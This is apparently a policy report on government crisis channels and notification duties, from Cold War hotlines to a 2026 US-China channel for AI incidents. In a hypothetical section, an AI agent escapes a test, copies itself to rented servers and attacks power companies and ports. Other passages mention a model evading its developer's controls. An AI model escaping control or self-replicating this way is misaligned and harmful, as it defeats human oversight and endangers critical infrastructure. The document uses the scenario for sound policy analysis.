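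Governments lack a clear severity threshold at which an AI incident becomes an emergency. RAND found none in 2025, and the European officials who spent their exercise arguing about whether they were in a crisis had none either. China has come closest. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) describes a guide that sorts generative AI incidents into ten categories and ranks them by factors including the importance of the affected services and data and the size of the losses. The guide is practical advice from a standards committee, and the categories MLex mentions, such as data leaks and cyberattacks, are familiar. But *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes a broad consensus emerging in China that the country should prepare for AI emergencies.

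Better evidence on delays could come soon. Under the reporting section reproduced by Counsel Stack, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report, starting on 1 January 2027, with anonymous, combined data on the incidents it has reviewed. New York's reports begin a year later. Both states ask for the date of each incident and will know when it was reported to them, so they could publish the typical delay, a far better measure than one false tip in Philadelphia.

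## What the record of hotlines and notification treaties shows

A government that knows about an incident may have to explain it to a rival before the rival draws its own conclusions. A crisis channel, often called a hotline, is a standing line of communication between governments for emergencies. It carries a message quickly and shows who sent it. A receiver who believes the message also has a reason to wait.

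A message is less reassuring the more likely an attacker would be to send it too. Suppose a country's leaders detect a missile launch and think there is a 40% chance it is an attack. The rival then tells them the launch is a test. If a peaceful rival would send that message 90% of the time and an attacker would send it as a trick 80% of the time, the leaders' estimate falls only to 37%. If an attacker would send it just 10% of the time, the estimate falls to 7%.

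A secure line can prove that a message came from the Kremlin, but not that it is true. Kennedy (1962), in *Letter From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev, October 25, 1962*, complained that the Soviet government had given explicit public and private assurances that it was sending no offensive weapons to Cuba. By the time he wrote, American spy planes had photographed the missiles there. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, points out that governments can also ignore a hotline or use it to make threats.

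### From Cuba to the hotline

Kennedy and Khrushchev spent the missile crisis exchanging letters that took hours to arrive. A messenger brought one from Khrushchev to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. on 26 October (9:43 a.m. in Washington), according to the *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962). The embassy had to translate the letter and send it by telegram, and the full text did not reach Washington until the evening. The next morning Moscow radio broadcast a second, tougher letter, and Kennedy's advisers spent part of that day's meeting trying to work out which of Khrushchev's messages had come first. Kennedy answered about 34 hours after the first letter reached the embassy.

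By the end of the Cuban missile crisis, both leaders were using the radio because it was faster than diplomatic channels. On 28 October, Khrushchev broadcast his offer to remove the missiles. Kennedy replied before the official text had reached him, as he explained in the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962).

Thomas Schelling and a magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, proposed a direct link in 1958, but talks stalled until the Cuban missile crisis showed why it was needed. The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on 20 June 1963 and opened the link on 30 August. It began as a pair of teletype machines, which print typed messages, joined by a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. The two sides later added satellites and fax machines, and they have used email since 2008, but the link has never been a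 red telephone. Each government has to keep its end running and deliver messages promptly to its leader, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* (1963).

*The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) explains that the hotline's designers chose text because a mistranslation, a clumsy phrase or a burst of temper on a telephone call could have made war more likely. Text also gives the receiver time to think before answering.

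### The hotline in two Middle Eastern wars

Neither government sent a substantive message over the Washington-Moscow hotline for nearly four years after it opened. On 5 June 1967, war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours, several of them armed by the Soviet Union. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote to President Johnson that morning, and the two leaders exchanged 20 messages before the war ended on 10 June, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

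The link worked best on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked an American spy ship, the USS *Liberty*. American aircraft flew towards the ship, and Soviet officers could easily have thought that the United States was joining the war. Johnson told Kosygin what the aircraft were doing, and Kosygin passed the explanation on to Egypt.

Johnson also used the link to deny Egypt's claim, repeated in Soviet media, that American aircraft had fought alongside Israel. American diplomats had already complained about the claim, with little effect. Johnson told Kosygin, "you know where our carriers are". Moscow asked its naval crews in the Mediterranean, who had seen no American aircraft taking part, and the accusation disappeared from Soviet media. The denial worked because the Soviet Union could check it. But Kosygin never told Johnson the result, so American diplomats kept rebutting the charge.

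On 10 June, with Israeli troops advancing into Syria, Kosygin threatened to take action, "including military", unless they stopped. Johnson replied calmly but, Miller reports, also ordered the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. Israel stopped fighting that day, but it had already taken the territory it wanted, so it is hard to tell how much the messages contributed.

Leaders using a fast link can also make decisions before information from other sources reaches them. During the exchange, a Soviet intelligence officer was supposed to find out informally how Washington would react if the Soviet Union intervened, but he met his American contact too late to affect the leaders' decisions. Simon and Simon conclude that the hotline is a poor channel for negotiating in a crisis, partly because ordinary diplomacy is slower.

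They also suspect that Kosygin's first message was a diversion, written before the war to buy time for the Arab armies. It mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had been fighting for hours. The evidence is circumstantial, and confusion in Moscow could explain the omission, but Johnson had no way of telling that day whether the message was a diversion.

In October 1973, during another Arab–Israeli war, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev used the hotline to protest that Israel was breaking a ceasefire. In *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*, Brezhnev (1973) asked for a speedy response and got one in 34 minutes. The following night, instead of using the hotline, he sent a much more dangerous message through the Soviet ambassador to Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state. In *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*,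 Brezhnev (1973) proposed that the two countries send troops together and warned that the Soviet Union might otherwise act alone. Hours before sending a written answer, American officials raised the alert level of their forces to DEFCON 3.

| Message | Time until the reply |
|---|---|
| Khrushchev's letter, 26 October 1962 | 34 hours |
| Kosygin's first hotline message, 5 June 1967 | 1 hour |
| Kosygin's hotline message, 6 June 1967 | 5 hours |
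| Brezhnev's hotline message, 23 October 1973 | 34 minutes |
| Brezhnev's message through his ambassador, 24 October 1973 | Nearly 8 hours |

The hotline removed most of the delay in delivering messages, but leaders still need time to consult and decide. On 5 June 1967, President Johnson took about an hour to answer Premier Kosygin, and transmission accounted for only two minutes of that (Johnson, 1967, *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*). Even the 34-minute reply in 1973 would have come too late to explain a missile launch, since a Russian missile reaches the United States in about 30 minutes. The hotline therefore suits crises that last for hours or days, while in shorter ones the explanation has to arrive before the event.

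### Notices sent in advance

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department and one in the Soviet defence ministry. Staff at the American centre work around the clock, test the line every two hours, and translate and forward notices of events such as missile launches. The two governments agreed the formats beforehand, so senior officials don't have to approve each notice. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) counts more than 25,000 notices under New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons.

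The centres can also send messages that no treaty requires. On 11 September 2001 the United States went to DEFCON 3, and the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the risk reduction centre to tell Moscow that the alert was not directed at Russia. The explanation mattered because the United States had used the same alert in 1973 as a deliberate signal to Moscow.

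Routine notices also make silence more alarming. In the missile launch example, suppose a peaceful rival gives notice 90% of the time and an attacker 10%. If no notice arrives, the estimated chance of an attack rises from 40% to 86%, so a lost notice could be worse than having no notification system.

In January 1995, Norwegian scientists told the Russian foreign ministry they would soon launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the crews who watched for missiles. President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases used to authorise a nuclear strike. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the Russian centre would have got the notice to the right people. This seems likely, because the centre was inside the defence ministry, whereas Norway's notice had to pass from one ministry to another.

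Rose Gottemoeller was the chief American negotiator of New START, so she is not a neutral judge of the centres. But she and Zhukov acknowledge that there is little public evidence that the centres have prevented a nuclear escalation. The number of notices shows that the line works, but does not show that it has prevented a war.

The centres have kept operating despite the collapse of most of the cooperation around them. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia kept sending notices under New START, with 891 that year. It suspended the treaty in February 2023, and TIME reported that the regular updates on its nuclear forces then stopped, leaving only occasional notices of ballistic missile launches. The American centre was still working around the clock in December 2024, according to *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NNRRC)* (Gamberini, 2024). The notices Russia ended had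 helped the United States verify arms limits, while the launch notices serve both countries, since neither gains if the other mistakes a test for an attack.

### Calls that Beijing did not take

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. By American accounts, Chinese officials did not answer calls for hours. China held the crew for 11 days.

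The United States and China agreed on a military hotline in 2008. One side requests a call and the other has 48 hours to respond, so the American defence secretary cannot reach a Chinese general directly. When Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in March 2009, the phone "just rang", a Pentagon adviser later recalled. Officials spoke about 24 hours later, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023).

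The equipment worked. David Sedney, who negotiated the agreement for the Pentagon, said that Chinese staff answered test calls and accepted holiday greetings, but when Americans raised anything sensitive, the staff promised to check with their leaders and nothing happened.

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Within hours, Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, who declined. China's defence ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. China said the balloon was a civilian airship and called the shoot-down an overreaction, according to Boise State Public Radio's *The Pentagon says China declined a phone call* (2023).

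RSIS (2023) argues that a quick call could have prevented an unnecessary crisis. A call before the shoot-down might have helped, but Austin called afterwards, when the two governments were arguing over the balloon's purpose and whether the United States had the right to destroy it. Wei was also the wrong person to settle that dispute, because he had lost his seat on the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, the previous October.

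American officials think China refuses calls to show displeasure. Ely Ratner, a senior Pentagon official, accused Beijing of opening and closing channels for this purpose. Another explanation is that China's leaders decide collectively and do not let generals improvise with foreigners, because an officer who answers immediately might say something the leadership later rejects.

Chinese analysts also worry that a reliable line would encourage risky American operations by making them safer. Fortune reports that China's leaders similarly see the hotline as a way for Americans to talk their way out of the consequences of a provocation. Its account is secondhand and comes mainly from American officials and analysts.

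The Chinese worry makes sense even if a hotline reduces the danger. Suppose one American patrol in a thousand ends in a collision, and one collision in ten becomes a serious crisis. If a reliable hotline meant that only one collision in 25 became a crisis, the United States would have to fly more than two and a half times as many patrols before crises became more frequent, which is unlikely. But China objects to the patrols themselves, and fear of an accident is one of the few things that might limit them, so telling Beijing that a hotline prevents accidents doesn't answer its objection.

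### Duties to report accidents and outbreaks

Governments have also tried to make notification a legal duty. The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union announced the accident on the evening of 28 April, after radiation had set off alarms at a Swedish power station. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Wilkinson and colleagues treat Chernobyl as a case where a disaster led to binding rules that Cold War tensions had blocked.

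The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to notify the International Atomic Energy Agency and affected countries "forthwith" of an accident that could spread dangerous radiation across a border. It sets no deadline in hours, and reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

Compliance has been uneven. Japan reported the Fukushima accident on the day it began in March 2011, but South Korea complained the next month that Japan had not warned it before releasing contaminated water into the sea. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear complex, but Russia denied an accident there and no state has reported one. The concentrations elsewhere in Europe were too low to be dangerous, so Russia could argue that the duty to notify did not apply.

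The International Health Regulations, in force since 2007, are more precise. A government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international health emergency. Like the American deadlines for AI incidents, this deadline does not penalise slow detection. The regulations partly make up for this by letting the WHO follow up unofficial reports with a government, which then has 24 hours to give an initial reply.

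On 31 December 2019, the WHO's office in China found a notice about pneumonia cases on the Wuhan health commission's website. The WHO asked China for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, about a day late. The delay made little difference because the virus had already been spreading for weeks.

Governments that report promptly can suffer for it. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, and within days many countries had banned travellers from southern Africa. The bans were an understandable precaution, but they gave other governments a reason to wait for more evidence before reporting.

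Duties to notify seem to work best when other countries can detect the event themselves, because a state then gains little by hiding it. Sweden detected radiation from Chernobyl, but no foreign instrument would detect an AI model evading its developer's controls inside a company's data centre.

### Leaders, officers and technical experts

Leaders can settle almost anything over a direct channel because they can give orders, but agreeing or refusing to talk is a political act for them. Officers know more about what their ships and aircraft are doing, although they may need permission to discuss it. Chinese officers do sometimes talk, as they did in October 2020 and January 2021, after intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack. General Mark Milley, then the top American officer, told his Chinese counterpart that none was coming. Officials had arranged the calls beforehand,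 and neither side had to justify anything that had already happened.

Technical experts can often start work before anyone knows who is to blame. The WannaCry ransomware, which locked computers and demanded payment, infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. In Britain, private companies and the new National Cyber Security Centre led the first response. Wilkinson and colleagues found that these responders shared information informally, which probably made them faster. An independent researcher registered an internet address that the malware checked, which stopped the spread by that evening.

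The informal network did not reach everyone. Some hospital organisations shut down their own systems because central advice had not come early enough. The researcher was also lucky, since he did not know that registering the address would stop the malware. And experts who can fix software cannot promise that their government will not retaliate. Wilkinson and colleagues note that WannaCry led to few new international arrangements, because no institution had the authority or a prepared mechanism to produce them.

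### When a channel has worked

According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, a channel needs someone to answer and pass the message to the responsible agencies, and to do both quickly. The Norwegian notice was not passed to the responsible agencies, and nobody answered the 2009 call to Beijing. Kosygin's threat in 1967 met all these requirements but made the crisis more dangerous, so meeting them is not enough. The sender must also want to calm the crisis, and the receiver needs some reason to believe that.

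That reason need not be trust. The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* (2023) considers whether hotlines can work without trust, and the case of the American carriers suggests that they can. Kosygin did not have to trust Johnson's message about the carriers, because Soviet ships could check it. When a message can't be checked, using the hotline privately may help. Simon and Simon argue in *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline* that leaders can trust each other temporarily if they treat the situation as a crisis and use the link privately and exclusively. A leader who also makes the message public may seem to be addressing voters.

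Practice before a crisis makes it more likely that a message gets through. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, call for a similar "habit of talking" between Washington and Beijing, which are planning an incident line for AI. Practice isn't enough, as Sedney's answered test calls show. The staff on the line also need permission to pass on bad news, and ideally to give a first answer, without waiting for their leaders to agree on a position.

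Finally, both sides need to know which events call for a message. The American and Soviet centres could exchange thousands of notices because their governments had agreed on what counted as a missile launch and what a notice about one should contain. Governments have no such agreement on what counts as a loss of control over AI.

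## The United States–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Each government's published summary of the agreement covered the channel in a single sentence. The Washington–Moscow hotline opened 71 days after the United States and the Soviet Union signed the agreement for it in 1963. On 5 December, the same number of days after the AI announcement, there was no public sign that the new channel was staffed.

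### Geneva and the gap that followed

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The meeting produced no joint statement or project, and Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares it to "setting up the table". The Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American controls on chip exports. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. The main result came that November, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

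The talks then stopped for almost two years. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department post that had helped lead it survived the change of American administration. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that one person who urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue found it not "particularly interested". Washington and Beijing kept negotiating about AI, but mostly about chips.

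### From Mythos to the September agreement

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company at first gave it only to selected organisations. It was the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small network. American officials said that alarm over Mythos in both capitals led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel for AI before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May. On 13 May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent foreign policy think tank, cited Mythos in an essay about the risks the two countries share, which gives some support to the claim that Beijing was alarmed.

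Trump and Xi discussed AI at their summit of 13–15 May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments would work out a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as criminals and terrorists. But Trump told Fox News it was hard to agree on guardrails "when we are competing with each other". On 19 May, China's foreign ministry announced an official AI dialogue. Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start.

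The talks finally took place in New York on the weekend of 19–20 September, when Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. Afterwards Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that the two had discussed AI-related issues. Four days later China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

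Xi then visited Washington. The White House published its account of the results late on 25 September, and China published its own the next day.

### One agreement in two versions

The American wording below comes from ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and the Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

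| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose of the talks | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text doesn't use it. Washington clearly means something broader than superintelligence in the ordinary sense, since Bessent uses the term for models that companies are already testing. Under the ordinary sense, the channel would cover no incident that has happened so far. Neither text defines its term, so an official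 who would rather not send a warning could use the ambiguity as an excuse.

Neither text defines an incident, and Bessent's descriptions have varied. On 20 September he spoke of incidents that could affect national security. By November he spoke of "serious" incidents, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that he wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about such incidents involving its own models.

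Those differences would matter in practice. If some of the websites on which Claude took unintended actions had belonged to Chinese ministries, the event would have been an "AI incident" in the ordinary sense, but it might not have been serious and probably wouldn't have threatened national security. An American official could reasonably have either told Beijing or kept quiet.

The texts also leave out who will staff the line, how soon a reply is due and what either government will do after an alert. Summit announcements often omit such details, and officials can add them later. The November dialogue was the obvious first opportunity to do so.

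### What happened next

On 8 October a reporter asked Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, when the dialogue's first meeting would be held and whether senior officials would attend. Mao suggested that the reporter ask the responsible Chinese department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*.

Bessent gave more detail in New York on 10 November. He said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He also said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

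Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for an hour on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI's safety risks, but it mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump also opposed global rules that might constrain AI at the summit. The next day Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed on keeping humans involved in military decisions, but he said nothing new about the incident line.

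It was still unclear in early December whether the promised dialogue had taken place. Officials may have met in Shenzhen without announcing it, or may count the leaders' conversation as the dialogue. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The United States and China are also negotiating a separate memorandum on military crisis communication, which China's September text promises to conclude "as soon as possible". It could matter for AI too, because a general who sees an unexplained cyberattack during a naval standoff needs to reach a general on the other side. By mid-November the negotiations were moving slowly because of disagreements within the American administration, according to South China Morning Post reporting summarised in *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Tserkovny, 2026). The negotiators were aiming to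 have the memorandum ready for the Shenzhen summit.

No report of a signing had appeared by early December. The two militaries held their regular maritime safety talks in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November and reviewed an existing memorandum on encounters at sea and in the air. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) doesn't mention the new memorandum.

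### A runaway model on the line

A hypothetical incident illustrates the harm the missing details could cause. An American company's AI agent escapes during an internal test, copies itself to rented servers and starts breaking into power companies and ports in the United States and China. For 72 hours, the two governments can still stop it if each shuts down the servers on its own territory, but after that it has spread to too many networks for this to work.

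The table compares a channel with nothing settled in advance and one whose details the two governments have already agreed. The hours are guesses.

| Step | Nothing settled | Details agreed |
|---|---|---|
| The company notices and tells Washington | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| Washington decides whether the event counts | 12 | 1 |
| Washington picks a sender and approves the wording | 8 | 1 |
| The message reaches the right officials in Beijing | 6 | 1 |
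| Beijing sends a first useful reply | 24 | 2 |
| The two governments agree on what each will do | 18 | 3 |
| **Total** | **88 hours** | **28 hours** |

If nothing is settled in advance, the response comes 16 hours too late. Some officials in Washington want to wait until they are sure the agent isn't a criminal's work. The Treasury negotiated the channel, but the cybersecurity agency has the evidence and the State Department wants to check the wording. In Beijing, the message arrives at a trade official's office in the middle of the night. Once it reaches the right people, they want their leaders' approval before they answer. The 24 hours allowed for this may be optimistic, since the 2008 military hotline gives the other side 48. The two governments then have to negotiate over whether Washington will hand over technical details of the agent and whether China will shut down servers that belong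 to paying customers.

A deadline for replies would help most. If Beijing had to send a first answer within two hours, the total would fall to 66 hours even with everything else unsettled. For the response to be in time, the company would also have to notice the escape and tell Washington within four hours if nothing were settled, or within 64 hours if the details were agreed. No protocol would help if the company took two months, as happened with the false tip in Philadelphia.

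Beijing could learn of an attack well before Washington's message arrives. Suppose the agent attacks a Chinese power company ten hours after it escapes. Under China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, the national authorities should have the operator's report within an hour and a half. If American officials' explanation doesn't reach the right people in Beijing until hour 46, Chinese leaders would see an attack from American servers and hear nothing from Washington for more than 34 hours. If the two governments had already agreed on the details, the wait would be less than 12 hours.

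An explanation that arrives a day and a half late may sound like an excuse. Americans who had attacked deliberately would also blame a runaway model, so the explanation would need to include evidence China could check, such as the addresses of the rented servers or a list of American victims. A standard form could require both, and staff could fill it in without waiting for a minister.

China could also send the first message and ask what was happening. But if the channel is only for warnings about a government's own models, as Bessent's wording suggests, it might not cover a question about the other government's models. Asking would also reveal to Washington which Chinese networks the agent had entered.

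The agreement also doesn't specify what equipment the line will use if the AI has compromised ordinary networks, as some of RAND's players feared. The Institute for Security and Technology, where Kelly and colleagues work, has a project, CATALINK, to build a resilient crisis communications system that might suit such an incident better.

### Who should be in the room

The two governments have changed their negotiators once. In Geneva, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, with support from the science ministry, the planning commission, the internet regulator and the industry ministry. Geopolitechs concludes that Washington treated the talks as a specialised discussion of security and risk, while Beijing treated them more as a way to stabilise the overall relationship.

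In 2026 economic officials took over. The September talks were part of the trade consultations, and Mao's answer in October suggests that the foreign ministry is no longer in charge of the subject in Beijing.

There is a good argument for having economic officials run the channel. Bessent and He already meet regularly and can bring an agreement to their presidents, whereas the Geneva talks depended on a post that disappeared after one election. Economic officials also reached agreement on the channel, which diplomats had not managed to do in 2024.

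But the arrangement ties AI safety to tariffs. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If the truce collapsed, Beijing might stop answering the AI line to show its displeasure, as American officials believe it has done with military calls. Trade officials are also poorly placed to assess malware in an overnight emergency.

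One solution is for ministers to run the dialogue and for the national teams that already respond to cyberattacks in each country to run the hotline. Like the staff of the American and Russian risk reduction centres, the engineers on these teams would need authority to send messages without a minister's approval.

The companies' role in the channel is harder to decide. Only the developer in the example can read its agent's instructions, so American officials could answer few of Beijing's questions without its engineers. But the developer would be unlikely to want its engineers to explain how a model works to a government whose companies compete with it. It might agree to supply answers for the American staff to pass on.

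### The case for starting small

A newsletter on Chinese AI safety collected the views Chinese scholars expressed around the May summit in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic". She preferred narrow projects, such as exchanges on how to test models, exercises on AI risks, agreement on terminology and a way to communicate about incidents. She also warned that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack, the error the channel would have to prevent in the example.

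Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, wanted the two governments to assess risks that cross borders, including loss of control over AI agents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favoured incident reporting and early warning, but only on equal terms. She wrote that China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules that the United States had set alone. Cai also argued that other countries, especially developing ones, should have a say in AI governance. They would have a stake in the incident line too, because a runaway agent could easily spread from the United States to Brazil, and a line between Washington and Beijing would not alert Brazil.

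Americans, including Kelly and colleagues and the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises, have asked for similarly practical measures. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy in Washington, thinks other countries may copy the notification mechanism.

The two sides agree more on the value of a narrow channel than on the wider talks around it. Bessent's aim in May was to keep powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. This aim is contentious because Chinese companies make the best models that anyone, including criminals and terrorists, can download. Cai warned against using security as an "all-purpose justification" for restricting open models, cloud services and scientific exchange. If the dialogue begins with a dispute over Chinese companies' right to publish their models, it may never get to deadlines and duty rosters.

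The two governments might do better to negotiate the channel separately from the question of open models, because a warning about a runaway model is useful whether or not they agree on that question. The channel may still need a rule for models that anyone can download. If a gang in a third country uses a Chinese model to attack American hospitals, it isn't obvious whether that is an incident involving one of China's models or an ordinary crime, and China's government may learn of it only from the news.

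### Chips and copied models

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The head of the chipmaker Nvidia had just resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, though Bessent said the presidents did not discuss it.

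Neither event stopped the meeting, so the channel can probably survive some hostility. Chip controls could still affect what the two governments tell each other. An honest report of a serious incident might reveal how much computing power a Chinese company had used and who had rented it to them. The United States could then cut off that source, so Chinese officials would have a good reason to leave the information out.

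American accusations of copying create a similar problem in the other direction. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. An American company that believes Chinese companies are copying its models will be reluctant to let officials explain to Beijing how one of them escaped, since the explanation might help somebody copy it. An alert can leave out most of that explanation. The server addresses, the type of target and the time of the first attack would be enough for China to start looking, and none of them would help much in building a model.

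Washington has also begun to describe Chinese AI as a threat in itself. In November Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. If China warned the United States about a Chinese model, American officials could therefore cite the warning as evidence for tighter controls.

### Whether either side would report its own failure

A government that reports a failure of its own gets embarrassment for certain and gratitude perhaps. It has a selfish reason to report only if silence could cost more. Let r be the cost of reporting, h the cost if the other side discovers the incident and suspects an attack or a cover-up, and q the chance that it does. Reporting is the better choice if

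r < qh

With r at 10 and h at 40, a government should report whenever q, the chance of discovery, is above 25%. The agent in the example has already broken into Chinese power companies, so q may be 90%. The expected loss from silence is then 36, and Washington should send the warning. If a model evades its developer's controls inside a laboratory and engineers catch it, q may be only 5%. The expected loss from silence is then 2, and Washington would probably say nothing.

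The channel is therefore most likely to carry warnings about attacks the other side has already noticed. Those warnings are still valuable because they can explain an attack that might otherwise look deliberate. A report from the laboratory would come much earlier and could help both countries avoid the same accident, but neither has much incentive to send one.

A rule requiring the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other would be hard to enforce, since neither government can see inside the other's laboratories. The US government often can't see inside American companies either, so Chinese officials could easily think it was hiding an incident it didn't know about.

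Lowering r looks more promising than threatening punishment. A single admission of failure each year would make headlines, but if there were fifty routine notices a year, each might attract no attention. Governments already give notice of missile tests without embarrassment. The two governments could begin with incidents that their companies have already made public, such as Claude's unintended visits to government websites, which would give staff some practice without revealing anything new. In the example, though, r would have to fall from 10 to below 2 before Washington had a selfish reason to report the laboratory incident, and a few harmless notices are unlikely to lower it that far.

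## Rules that slow escalation down

A warning sent over an incident line helps only if the receiver's weapons have not already responded. Governments can also slow the response by requiring a person to approve it, requiring a delay in automated systems, or changing how their forces behave.

| Rule | What it delays | Who can check it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person must approve an attack | Each attack, until someone agrees | Hardly anyone outside the armed force | Slower attacks, or more staff |
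| A machine must wait before it fires | Each attack, by seconds | The state's own auditors | The first shot at close range |
| An automatic halt, as on stock exchanges | Everybody at once | The exchange, which war lacks | Advantages lost during the pause |
| Rules of conduct for ships and aircraft | The point at which a crew feels threatened | The crews on the other side | Some freedom to harass |
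| No nuclear launch on warning | Retaliation, by an hour or more | Inspectors, if the missiles are altered | Silo missiles, in a surprise attack |

### Promises of human control

Presidents Biden and Xi made the best-known promise of human approval in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called it the first such statement by the two countries. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), matches it and adds that humans should have this control "instead of AI".

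The Lima promise covers the decision but not the information behind it. It would be kept even if a president had seven minutes to decide and saw only an AI's summary of the satellite data. France and Britain went further, promising human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The United States used similar words in its 2022 nuclear policy review. Interpreting a warning is part of informing a decision, so this wording covers the work that armed forces are most eager to give to AI.

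In November 2026, Trump and Xi discussed a broader promise in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who calls AI "SI", described it on television the next day. According to AsiaOne, he said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

Those phrases could mean very different things. A rule for any military decision would cover a single drone strike. A rule only for starting major operations would have let software choose all of the first day's thousand targets in Iran, as long as a president had ordered the campaign. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control". Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

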